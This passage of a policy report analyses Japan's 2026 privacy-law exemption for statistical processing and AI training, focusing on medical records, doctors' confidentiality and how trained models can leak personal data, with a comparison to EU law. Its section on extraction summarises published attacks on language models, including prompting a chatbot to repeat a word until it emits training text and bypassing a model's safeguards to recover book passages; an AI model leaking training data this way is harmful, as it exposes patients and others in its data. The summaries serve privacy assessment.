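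For years it was unclear which hospitals counted as academic research institutions. In spring 2022 researchers learned that hospitals outside universities did not. This threatened observational studies, in which researchers examine what happened to past patients without changing anyone's treatment. The Japanese Medical Science Federation (日本医学会連合), an umbrella body for medical societies, protested to the PPC on 2 May, and later that month the PPC revised its published answers. The federation told its members in *個人情報保護法のガイドラインに関するＱ＆Ａの更新について* (2022) that the revision avoided the immediate problem but left the definition wrong, because care and research belong together.

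The 2026 amendment will change the definition in Article 16(9) to expressly include hospitals and other institutions whose purpose is to provide medical care. A private hospital and an AI company could then study scans together under the research exception. But Watanabe warns that the exception does not cover sales or product development presented as research. If the company mainly wants a product to sell, the hospital needs another legal basis for sharing the scans.

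### The Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act

The Diet passed this special law in 2017, and it took effect in May 2018. Kuroda writes that officials conceived it around 2013, when agencies, companies and medical societies were each building databases that nobody could link. He describes the law as a way to connect them.

The Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2024), in *次世代医療基盤法の施行状況と今後の対応について*, describes how it works:

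1. A hospital, clinic or municipality notifies each person that it will supply their medical information. Anyone can have the supply stopped.
2. It sends the records to a company that the government has certified after a strict examination.
3. The company anonymises or pseudonymises them. Its staff have a duty of confidentiality backed by penalties.
4. Universities, drug makers and other developers use the processed data for medical research and development. They may not re-identify anyone.

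At first the companies could supply only anonymised data, which meant deleting unusual values and the names of rare diseases. An amendment promulgated on 26 May 2023 added pseudonymised data, which can include both. It took effect on 1 April 2024, according to an education ministry notice to schools. Pseudonymised records are easier to trace back to a patient, so only users that the government has also certified may receive them.

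The system has grown slowly. The Japan Medical Association's *医療等情報の利活用に関する日本医師会の見解* (2025) reports that 158 institutions and municipalities in 37 prefectures were supplying data to three certified companies by the end of July 2025. The companies held records on about 2.85 million, 2.16 million and 110,000 people. Some people may be counted more than once, so the total is at most about 5.1 million, or roughly 4 percent of the population.

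The second-largest of these companies, J-MIMO, belongs to the association. J-MIMO listed 13 projects that had received its data, nine of them run by private companies. One project used generative AI to build a healthcare system, and another trained a model for a service that predicts people's health. A committee of 12 reviews applications. Its members include doctors, lawyers, an employee of Hitachi and a woman listed only as a resident of Tokyo.

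About 0.1 percent of the people notified for J-MIMO opted out. That suggests few patients object strongly to this kind of use, though some may never have read the notice.

### What the exemption adds

Under the exemption, a hospital will be able to give the same records to an uncertified company if the company uses them only for statistical processing.

| | Research exception | Next-Generation Act | The exemption |
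| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can receive records from a hospital | A research institution, or a partner in joint research | A certified company | Any business that meets the conditions |
| What patients get | Usually notice and an opt-out | Individual notice and an opt-out | A public notice |
| Who checks beforehand | Usually an ethics committee | The government, then a review committee | The hospital |
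| Permitted use | Academic research | Medical research and development | Statistical processing |

Watanabe recounts that members of the Centrist Reform Alliance in the lower house called this a "reversal". They argued that the Diet had written a special law because medical data needs particular care, and that the general law would now be looser than the special one. The government replied that certification would defeat the exemption's purpose. It also said the two laws have different aims, since the APPI covers every field and the exemption removes the consent requirement only for statistical processing.

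The government is right that the two routes are not interchangeable. A recipient under the exemption may not pass the records on and may produce only general findings. A drug maker that wants to study individual patients' histories, or to submit such data to the drug regulator, will still need the special law or another basis. Certified companies also receive records with the names still on them, so named data leaves the hospital under both laws.

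But a developer that wants to train a diagnostic model could use either route, and the exemption's requirements are lighter. The lawyer Masako Mizumachi had warned about this kind of choice in *医療情報の活用と個人情報保護* (水町, 2025), slides she prepared before the bill existed. If a safety helmet is too much trouble to put on, she wrote, people will wear a cap instead. She wanted the law to make the methods with the lowest privacy risk the easiest to choose, but the amendment makes a riskier method easier for this developer.

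The small numbers under the special law give some support to the government's view that certification keeps users out, but they don't prove that certification is the cause. In December 2025 the Japan Medical Association asked the government to reduce the paperwork for opt-outs, and Mizumachi blames complicated, overlapping legal bases. The government could have addressed both problems and kept certification for medical records.

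A patient who has already told her hospital not to give her records to a certified company has opted out only under the special law. The exemption's conditions don't stop the hospital from giving those records to an uncertified company.

### A doctor's duty of confidentiality

Article 134 of the Penal Code makes it a crime for doctors, pharmacists and certain other professionals to disclose, without a justifiable reason, a secret they learned through their work. The maximum penalty is six months in prison or a fine of 100,000 yen. This duty is separate from the APPI, so it applies even where the APPI does not require consent.

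Members of the Diet asked whether a doctor who shares records under the exemption would be safe from prosecution. A parliamentary vice-minister at the health ministry replied that using the exemption does not by itself justify the disclosure, and that justification depends on all the circumstances, including whether the disclosure was appropriate. Following the exemption's rules on notices, written agreements, security, and limits on use and onward sharing is one factor in the doctor's favour.

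A hospital's lawyer who has checked the notices, the agreement and the developer's security can tell management that the transfer complies with Article 27(1) of the APPI, but she can't promise the doctors that it complies with the Penal Code. A court might also consider the medical value of the project, whether patients had a chance to refuse, and whether the hospital was paid, and she doesn't know how much weight these factors carry. The court would not have to follow the ministry's view.

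The risk also falls on individual doctors and pharmacists, who can be prosecuted under Article 134 even if the hospital's management made the decision to share the records. A radiologist could reasonably ask for more than the lawyer's assurance that the company's paperwork is in order.

Removing identifying details is probably the best protection. Under the APPI, a record without them is still personal data if the hospital can match it to a patient, but confidentiality depends more on what the recipient learns. It is harder to argue that a doctor has disclosed a patient's secret if the developer can't tell whose it is. The hospital's lawyer might also advise offering patients an opt-out. The exemption does not require one, but it would help to show that the hospital had respected its patients' wishes.

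**Research ethics.** The exemption removes consent rules in the APPI but does not mention the government's ethics guidelines for life-science and medical research involving people. If a hospital's AI project counts as medical research, the hospital may still need an ethics committee's approval and an opt-out for patients, in which case the exemption would make little difference. If the project counts only as product development, a company could face fewer checks than a university that wants to study the same scans.

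In its resolution, the upper house committee asked the government to settle these questions in revised guidance for the medical field, explaining how sharing medical histories relates to doctors' confidentiality and to the ethics guidelines. It also asked the government to respect any special provisions in other laws. Watanabe considers the revised guidance the most important practical issue for hospitals and research bodies. The guidance can't change the Penal Code, but it could specify which precautions the health ministry considers sufficient.

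### The minister's example: pancreatic cancer images

Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, used to be an emergency doctor. Soon after taking office, he said that difficulties with medical data had often left him "frustrated" and that he was eager to make the data easier to use, according to Jiji Press' *New Digital Minister Seeks National Debate on Medical Data Use* (2025). During the debate on the bill, he cited the example of images that show how pancreatic cancer changes over time. He said that this work does not require names and that the government would ask hospitals to delete clearly unnecessary information before sharing data.

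Suppose a developer wants to train a model to spot early signs of a cancer in CT scans. It asks a hospital for ten years of scans from patients who later developed the cancer and patients who did not. The consent exemption covers only data that the developer needs, so the hospital has to check the records item by item.

| Item | Does the developer need it? | What the hospital could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
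| Name, address, phone and insurance number | No | Delete them, including any copies in the image files |
| Hospital patient number | Only to connect one patient's scans | Replace it with a code |
| Date of birth | Only the age | Give the age at each scan |
| Scans, scanner model and settings | Yes | Keep them |
| Diagnosis and test results | Yes, so that the model learns which scans showed cancer | Keep them |
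| Scan dates | The intervals, and perhaps the dates | Hard to judge |
| Rare conditions | Sometimes | Hard to judge |
| Doctors' notes | Parts of them | Hard to judge |

Even the first row takes some care, because a scan's file usually includes the patient's name in its technical data, and some machines also print the name on the image itself. A program that edits only the data fields will miss the printed name.

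Dates matter because the developer wants to see how a pancreas changes over time. The hospital could move all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which keeps the intervals and hides the real dates. The developer may still want the real dates if, for example, the hospital bought a new scanner in April 2023 and its images look different from then on. Without those dates, the model might treat the change of scanner as a change in the disease. But real dates can identify people, such as a local politician whose hospital admission was reported in a newspaper that gave the day.

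**Rare conditions** raise a similar conflict. Some patients have an inherited disease that inflames the pancreas and increases the risk of cancer. If the training data doesn't show which patients have it, the model may misread their scans. But if the hospital has treated only one such patient aged 34, a colleague or relative could recognise her from her condition and age. The hospital could give an age range, or leave her out and accept that the model will work less well for people like her. The special law addresses this conflict by letting pseudonymised data include rare conditions but restricting the data to certified users. The exemption does not limit use to certified users.

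Doctors' notes are the hardest records to anonymize. A note might describe a shadow on a cancer patient's scan, which the AI developer needs, and then add that her brother died of the same cancer at the same hospital and that she runs the bakery by the station. Deleting her name would not hide who she is. Of the two personal details, only the family history might be medically useful.

Experts who met in February 2026 to discuss pseudonymising notes under the special law faced the same difficulties. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, some suggested replacing real names with other names instead of deleting them, which is safer because a real name that the software misses looks like the replacements. They proposed that doctors and privacy engineers check the work of AI systems that process the notes. But they thought it would be hard to set a numerical standard or provide one test dataset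 for everyone, because hospitals write their notes differently. They also warned that a generative model trained on the notes might output sensitive details, and accepted the proposed method partly because someone reviews each request for data. Under the exemption, the hospital would have to do that review itself.

### Doctors, patients and developers

The Japan Medical Association opposed the exemption from the start. Its opinion of 14 March 2025 used the phrase "extremely dangerous", which the magazine FACTA later quoted. The opinion also matches the unattributed passage on medicine in the PPC's 2025 consultation. The association pointed out that even a treating doctor must confirm a patient's identity and get the patient's consent before opening past records through the national online system. It also complained that the PPC had published its plan before discussing it with the people affected.

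Six months later the association told a Cabinet Office panel that the amendment would be "a major brake" on the use of medical data for research. As a precedent, it cited the new digital insurance card. Errors in linking people to their health insurance records had made the public distrustful, and the association considered this distrust the biggest reason the card had spread slowly. The association has an interest here, since J-MIMO could lose users to a route that needs no certification. But its argument about trust is still serious, because patients who fear that their records will be shared may tell their doctors less.

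Medical researchers' main bodies also objected to the change, even though it would give researchers easier access to data. On 18 June 2026 the Japanese Medical Science Federation and the Japan Association for Medical Informatics sent the PPC a letter. *２０２６年 個人情報保護法改正案「統計・AI 例外（第 30 条の 2 第 5 項）」を懸念する意見書* cites Australia's national health record system in 2019 and the British health service in 2021 as cases where neglecting public trust held back the use of data. The two bodies objected that only the hospital assesses in advance whether an AI company can keep data safe, and that a fine after misuse does not protect the patient from the harm.

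They urged the PPC to have the bill limit shared medical data to the minimum necessary, which they said would mean pseudonymising it, and impose security duties on recipients. They seem to have overlooked Article 30-2(14) of the bill, which already applies the Act's security duties to recipients. Their objection to making hospitals assess AI companies is stronger, because a town clinic will not have the specialists for this that a university hospital may have.

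On 13 July 2026, three days after the law passed, the Japan Federation of Democratic Medical Institutions, a network of hospitals and clinics, issued a statement calling for an early revision. It noted that genetic information also reveals things about a patient's relatives. It wanted the Act itself to require organisations to make people unidentifiable before using their data.

Patient groups took part in the government's wider discussion. 内閣府's *健康・医療・介護ワーキング・グループ（第10回）議事録* (2026) lists the national federation of cancer patient groups and PPeCC, another patient organisation, among those at a hearing on 11 March about which medical data should be available to organisations without consent. Cancer patients may have reason to want both more research and more control over their data, so their opinion of the exemption cannot be inferred from the doctors' objections or the low opt-out rate under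 the special law.

Companies and researchers who wanted the data mostly asked for clearer rules. In the PPC's 2025 consultation, one respondent asked it to confirm that medical research counts as producing statistics when it collects data by disease and treatment to describe the features of a disease. Another supported relaxing the consent requirement but thought it could be dangerous to let anyone use medical data. This respondent suggested certifying users in advance or having the data's manager review each request. In February 2025, the head of legal affairs at Aillis, a health AI company, also spoke to the government's data policy panel.

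### Other health-data reforms

The exemption is one of several changes to how Japan handles health data, and some of the others may give developers a better source than individual hospitals. In December 2025 the Diet amended the Medical Care Act and related laws, aiming to bring electronic records to nearly all medical institutions by the end of 2030. A national service will let institutions share three kinds of document, such as referral letters, and six categories of information, such as diagnoses. Ochiai explains that a hospital can supply this information without the patient's consent, but another institution needs consent to view it.

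The government also plans to turn the service into a research database. It already has nine public health databases, including one of insurance claims and one of cancer cases. It is preparing to let researchers use these in pseudonymised form and link them to data from the certified companies. A developer could then follow patients across hospitals, which it could not easily do with files from one hospital under the exemption. Health ministry guidelines from September 2024 already explain how to pseudonymise medical data for AI and which legal basis suits each stage of development.

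A larger reform may follow. In September 2025 the Cabinet Office opened a panel to design a national system for using health data, taking account of the EU's new rules (内閣府, 2025). The panel is considering a special law, and the government aims to submit any bill to the Diet in 2027. The panel's interim report of January 2026, quoted in 内閣府 (2026), proposes a common patient identifier so that researchers can analyse different databases together.

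The panel has discussed giving patients more say than the exemption does. A Cabinet Office paper of May 2026 records the opinion that few patients understand research uses well enough to give real consent, so a committee including patients and members of the public should review each use. This opinion was based on the assumption that patients can find out what their data is used for and opt out. Another suggestion was to let people opt out once, through the government's online portal, because separate notices and opt-outs burden every hospital.

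The Japan Medical Association prefers to expand the existing special law step by step, because one national collection could leak on a huge scale. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations wants legislation on patients' rights and a separate medical privacy law before any such system begins. It argued for this in *医療等情報の利活用の在り方に関する意見書* (2026), published the day before the government promulgated the APPI amendment.

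If the Diet passes a health-data law in 2027, hospitals could know its terms before the exemption takes effect, possibly as late as July 2028. Many hospitals may wait for that law, since rules written for medical records could make it clear to their doctors when sharing is justified.

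## Can a trained model reveal the people in its data?

The exemption rests on the assumption that no information about individuals remains in the finished product. Witnesses who wanted stronger protection disputed this in both houses of the Diet, testifying that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) does not anonymise the data. They argued that a model trained on personal information may still be personal information, because someone may be able to reconstruct records from it or work out whose records the developer used.

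The government replied that the exemption requires developers to process the data until the result is no longer information about an individual. According to Watanabe (渡邉), it said this result is more general than even pseudonymised or anonymised information, and that the risk of re-identification or leaks is therefore extremely low.

That reply describes what the law requires of a finished model, while the witnesses were talking about what training does. A developer can train a model in the usual way and still fail to meet that requirement. European regulators also judge case by case whether a model is anonymous.

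The retailer's umbrella model easily meets the requirement. If it consists of a few hundred numbers describing how rain affects sales in each district, it can't store the purchases of 100,000 people. A language model, by contrast, has billions of parameters, and its developer trains it to predict exact words.

### How a model stores text

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make the correct next token in its training text slightly more likely. Most of the improvement comes from learning general patterns, such as grammar or how often "insulin" appears near "diabetes". But storing a passage also improves the model's predictions for that passage, and ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. Researchers say that a model has memorised a passage from its training data if it can reproduce the passage and could not plausibly have guessed it.

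Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models memorise more of their training data, and that passages repeated more often in the data are more likely to be memorised. They also recovered more text when they gave the model a longer piece of the original to continue. Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorisation, but a model can still memorise a passage that appears only once.

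A model can't store everything in its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while developers may train it on tens of terabytes of text.

This makes it unlikely that a model has stored any particular forum post, but a sentence that gives a name and an illness takes up very little space. If the model stored nothing else, 3.6 gigabytes would hold 36 million sentences of 100 characters each. Most of the capacity goes to more general information, and the developer can't easily tell what is in the rest.

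### Getting the text back out

Extraction means prompting a model until it outputs passages from its training data. Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated hundreds of thousands of samples from GPT-2, checked the 1,800 that seemed most likely to be memorized, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some of the 604 contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. They also extracted passages that appeared in only one training document.

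Developers later trained chatbots to behave as assistants, which hid much of this memorization. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues got around that training by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to output other text, including passages from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 of these passages for about $200.

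In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 percent before refusing to continue.

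These figures are weak evidence of how often a model would reveal information about an ordinary person, because copies of a famous novel are all over the web. The woman whose neighbour mentioned her diabetes probably appears on one page. A model is more likely to reveal a man's arrest if hundreds of news sites reported it, and it may still do so years after a court acquits him. The experiment is better evidence that safeguards can stop a chatbot from reciting a passage without removing the passage from its parameters.

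### Working out whose record went in

Membership inference does not recover a record. The tester already has one and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it.

A simple test measures how well the model predicts the record, since models tend to predict text from their training data better than similar text they weren't trained on. But some sentences are easy for any model to predict, so a stronger test compares the result with results from reference models, some trained with the record and some without it.

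The harm in learning that a person's data was used to train a model depends on whose data the developer collected. Learning that a general language model was trained on someone's blog reveals almost nothing about them, because the developer collected much of the public web. But if a developer trained a model only on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, learning that a man's record was in the data reveals his diagnosis.

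For general language models, the evidence partly supports the government. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on a large collection of web text. They measured how often their test ranked a random record from the training data above a random one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. In realistic conditions the score stayed below 0.7, which is weak, and few outsiders could afford to train the reference models. The average also reveals little about the most exposed people, since a test that fails for most records may still work for a few unusual ones.

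### Medical models

A trained model is more likely to reveal people in hospital data than people in web text, because hospital datasets are smaller, developers often train on them several times, and each record concerns one patient.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li and colleagues (2025) studied language models adapted for medical use. In one setting, they fine-tuned models on more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health system. They found memorisation in every setting, at higher rates than those reported for general models. Some of the memorisation was useful, because a medical model should reproduce treatment guidelines accurately, but some of it was of sensitive clinical content.

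Some models learn from coded events, such as diagnoses and test results, rather than prose. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for such models. The more of a patient's record the tester supplied, the more likely the model was to reveal something else from it. The researchers don't treat every such disclosure as harmful, since a person who needs the dates and values of a dozen blood tests to learn anything more must already have access to the patient's file. The danger is greater if the model reveals more when given only the patient's age, sex and one rare condition.

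For a developer training on the hospital scans from the earlier example, this suggests testing the finished model on the patients who are easiest to recognise, because a model with a good average result could still reveal the one 34-year-old with an inherited pancreatic disease.

### What a model can infer

A model can also reveal a fact about a person that isn't in its training data. Suppose a woman with diabetes writes online about avoiding certain foods, checking her feet and carrying sweets in her bag, but never mentions her condition. Even if the developer never collected her posts, someone who pastes them into a chatbot may get the right diagnosis, because the model contains general knowledge about how people with diabetes live.

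In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues tested how well language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from what real Reddit users had written. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time. Models have become much more capable since then.

Deleting the woman's data from the training set would not help her, and neither would any method that only prevents memorisation. The exemption allows developers to produce the general findings that make the inference possible. If the chatbot's user is a business, the ordinary rules cover what it does with the answer, but they may not treat a guessed illness as sensitive.

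The government described one limit on developers. When Diet members asked about AI that links parents' income to school results, an official answered, according to Watanabe's July slides, that it would be unlawful to create and publish a model while foreseeing that it was likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. This could apply to a company that builds a tool to identify members of a religious minority for employers. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because the developer can foresee misuse but not who will commit it or against whom.

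### Protections before and during training

The Diet discussed several privacy-enhancing technologies. Watanabe sorts them by whether they apply before the provider shares the data, during training, when the model produces output, or afterwards. Participants in the debate stressed that developers should combine them, which makes sense because each one has weaknesses.

**Removing identifiers** is the simplest protection. If a developer deletes a patient's name before training, the model can't output her name next to her diagnosis, even if it memorises the rest of the note. This takes little work for a table and much more for free text. It fails when the remaining details identify her, and AI has made that more likely. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka, Swanson et al., 2026) used language models to match pseudonymous accounts and texts to the people behind them.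 In its best result, the system found 68 percent of the true matches, compared with almost none for the best older method, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct.

**Differential privacy** limits how much one record can change the result. The developer adds random noise during training, so that the model would probably have turned out much the same without that record. Formally, a training method M satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

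P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy loss, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. If δ is zero and ε is 1, including a patient's record can make any given result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the developer used a particular person's record. The table shows how confident the attacker could become after studying the model, in the worst case and ignoring δ.

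| Epsilon | Largest change in the likelihood of a result | Attacker's highest possible confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

Real attacks usually fall well short of this limit. Even so, a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its epsilon tells patients very little about how well their data is protected.

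Differential privacy makes results less accurate. A hospital that publishes a count of patients can protect each of them by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the count will be off by about 10 on average. That makes no difference to a national total of 30,000 but makes a village total of 3 useless. A model trained with differential privacy loses information about rare diseases in the same way.

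In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it had trained from the start with differential privacy, at an ε of 2. Google's tests found no detectable memorisation, but by its own comparison the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person, so someone whose illness appears in 500 sequences does not get the full protection that a single appearance would. Differential privacy also lets a model learn general patterns, so it does not stop the model from being used to infer personal details from someone's posts.

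In **federated learning**, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends only the parameter changes to the developer, which combines them. The developer never holds the records, so it can't sell or lose them. This would address much of the medical associations' objection to sharing, but each site needs computers, technical staff and records in a compatible format, which a town clinic is unlikely to have.

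The changes themselves can reveal the data. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) showed that, under some conditions, someone who receives them can reconstruct the exact text behind them, for batches of up to 128 passages. Hospitals can reduce this risk by encrypting the changes so that the developer sees only their total. The combined model may still memorise details about a patient, as could a model the developer trained in one place.

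**Encrypted computation** lets a company analyse data without decrypting it. Two supermarkets could count the customers they share without reading each other's lists. The calculations take far longer than ordinary ones, which is tolerable for a count but a serious obstacle to training a large model. The method protects the inputs from whoever runs the computers, but the decrypted result can reveal as much as one computed without encryption. It therefore does not protect against a model memorising personal data.

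**Synthetic data** consists of invented records that imitate the statistical patterns in real ones. A developer can train a model on the records of 100,000 fictional patients, but the generator that produces them is built from real patients' records and can memorise them. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) found that synthetic text alone could help a tester work out which real records were used to produce it. Rare patients are again a problem, because the generator must either leave them out or risk describing a real person.

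### Filters and unlearning

**Output filters** check a model's response before the user sees it and block names, phone numbers or medical details. They are cheap, and a developer can improve them after release without retraining the model. But they can easily be too strict. For example, a filter that blocks every name next to an illness would stop a chatbot from discussing a politician's publicly announced cancer.

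A filter that looks for exact copies of training text misses copies with small changes. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr, Nasr and colleagues, 2022) showed that a change of style was enough to get memorised text past such a filter. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter, so a developer that plans an open release has to deal with memorisation before or during training.

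**Unlearning** is the attempt to remove information from a trained model. The reliable way is to delete the record and retrain from scratch, but for a large model this is far too expensive to do for each request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters until the model stops giving the unwanted answer, which may only hide the information. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. On average, the models kept 21 percent of the information meant to be removed. After they were compressed to 4-bit numbers, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, they had 83 percent of it.

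The developer could therefore honestly tell the woman with diabetes that it had removed her information from its model, and a customer could later restore that information by accident.

The government told the Diet that Japan has a high technical standard in these technologies. It promised only that the PPC would study how well they work and how to encourage companies to adopt them. The umbrella model needs none of them and a public model trained on doctors' notes may need several, which is a good reason not to require one method for everyone. The law could still require developers to test what their models reveal.

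### When a model reveals someone anyway

A developer could delete names from hospital notes, remove duplicates, test the model and add a filter, and the model could still reveal who a patient is. A year later, for example, a user might find a prompt that makes it describe the cancer patient who runs the bakery by the station.

Article 2(13) seems to make this a breach, because the result of statistical processing must not be information about an individual. The government interpreted the law more leniently. According to Watanabe, it told the Diet that a developer would not automatically break the exemption's rules or face an administrative fine if it had processed the data as necessary and taken reasonable technical measures. The government said that rare combinations of attributes, unstructured data and membership inference might prevent a developer from removing every link to an individual.

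The government includes membership inference in that list, so it appears to accept that a successful test counts as a remaining link, even if the model never outputs any of the record. This is a demanding standard for the result, but the answer offsets it by judging developers on their precautions.

A standard of "reasonable technical measures" is fair to careful developers. The evidence suggests that no affordable method reduces the risk to zero, so without such a standard they could never be sure of complying. But those words do not appear in the definition, and an official's answer would not bind a court. The government plans to give examples of technical methods in guidelines and to use checklists. A developer that still follows a 2028 checklist in 2030 could be careless if researchers have found a cheap new attack in the meantime.

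The answer covers failures that happen despite precautions. A developer would find it harder to rely on that answer once the user has reported the prompt, because it would then know about the link and could hardly call it reasonable to leave the model online unchanged.

The case falls far below the 1,000-person threshold for a fine if the PPC counts only the woman with the bakery. But if it decides that the model was never the product of statistical processing, it could count every patient whose notes the developer used.

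The patient is in a weaker position than the developer. Her rights under Article 35 may cover any notes the developer still holds. Whether she can demand changes to the model depends on whether its parameters contain personal data, which is unsettled, and on whether unlearning works.

The government also said that wrongfully restoring personal information from statistical results would count as improper acquisition, and that using the restored information for another purpose would break the exemption's rules. This may deter a Japanese data broker, but it will do less to deter an anonymous user abroad. Guidelines should make clear that researchers may test models for leaks, since developers often learn about leaks that way.

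### Why the government rejected audits in advance

No general technique can prove that the personal information a model learned has been completely erased. Starting from this fact, the government preferred later investigations to prior reviews or third-party audits.

The technical point is correct, and it is a good argument against certifying that a model contains no one's personal data. It is a weaker argument against testing, which can be useful without proving that everyone's data is safe. An auditor could add invented patients to the training data, such as a Mr Sato with a made-up patient number, and later check whether the model completes his record. The auditor could also run known extraction methods and report how often they succeed.

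An investigator who starts later has the same technical problem and less time to solve it. If the PPC finds that a model reveals information about patients, it still can't prove that the developer has removed it, and thousands of people may already have downloaded a copy. An investigation also can't start until someone notices the problem, and the baker may never learn that a model describes her.

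The better argument for the government's choice is that auditing every project would burden the PPC's small staff and businesses such as retailers forecasting umbrella sales, with almost no gain in privacy. The government could have avoided most of that burden by requiring independent tests only when a developer trains a large model on sensitive information and releases the model to the public.

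## How the European Union handles the same question

The EU's GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, including in-house uses that the APPI leaves largely free. Consent is only one of the six bases in Article 6, and it has never been the general rule for AI training. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. A developer that crawls the web can't ask everyone whose data it collects for consent and has no contract with them, so it usually relies on legitimate interests.

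### The test for legitimate interests

A company that relies on this basis has to pass a test with three parts:

1. It must have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify.
2. It must need the personal data. If anonymised data or a smaller amount would work as well, the company fails here.
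3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. This depends on how private the data is, whether people could reasonably expect the use, whether they are children, and what the company does to protect them.

The developer carries out the test itself, and a regulator or court may later disagree with the result. A model that forecasts umbrella sales from purchase records would probably pass, but one trained on posts from a closed support group for divorced parents would probably fail the third part, because the members wrote the posts for each other.

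Japan's exemption has no equivalent of the third part of the European test, which weighs interests case by case, because the PPC preferred fixed categories. The European test relies heavily on companies to judge their own case fairly.

People can also object to the use of their data under Article 21, if they give reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. So that people can use this right, the GDPR requires companies to inform them when it obtains their data from someone else. A developer that has copied millions of pages can usually argue that contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. It then publishes a notice instead, much as a company using the Japanese exemption will.

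The right is most useful before training starts. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, calls it largely theoretical afterwards because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model. The weak results of unlearning methods support that view.

### Sensitive data

Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation and a few other matters, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. A developer therefore needs two permissions for a diagnosis, one under each article. (Criminal records have a separate rule in Article 10.)

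One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". It applies if a woman blogs about her own diabetes, but not if only a neighbour has mentioned it on a forum. Japan's exception before 2026 was similar but wider, because it also covered data published by the news media and government bodies.

The Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 strictly. In 2022 it held that sensitive data can include information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, such as a spouse's name that indicates someone's sexual orientation. Under the PPC's guidelines, by contrast, a record that a customer bought a religious book is not sensitive, even though it may suggest the customer's religion. In 2023 the court held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole operation under the prohibition.

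The 2023 judgment would make almost every large collection of web pages unlawful if it were applied literally to crawling. Developers have a better precedent in a 2019 case on search engines, whose operators also index sensitive pages without knowing it. In that case the court said the prohibition applies within the limits of what a search engine operator can do, mainly when someone asks it to remove a link. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether AI developers can use the same argument, which is the central question about European law on scraping.

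### Research and statistics

Article 5 of the GDPR generally treats research and statistics as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected personal data. Recital 162, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, describes the result of statistical processing as aggregate data, not personal data. This is nearly the same as the test in Japan's Article 2(13).

Unlike Japan's definition, the recital also requires that nobody use the result, or the data behind it, to support measures or decisions about a particular person. Under the Japanese definition, a developer can at least argue that training a model on 50,000 employees' files is statistical, even if employers later use the model to score applicants. The European wording rules that argument out. One respondent to the PPC's 2025 consultation wanted a similar ban.

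In other respects, the European allowance gives companies less freedom. It lets a company reuse data for a new purpose, but the company still needs a legal basis and safeguards, such as pseudonymisation where the work allows it. Using sensitive data also requires a specific EU or national law. One such law is section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which permits research and statistics on sensitive data without consent if the company's interests substantially outweigh the individual's. For large AI models, regulators have mostly applied the legitimate interests test rather than the statistics rules.

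### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed AI training in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. The Irish regulator had asked for it because most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

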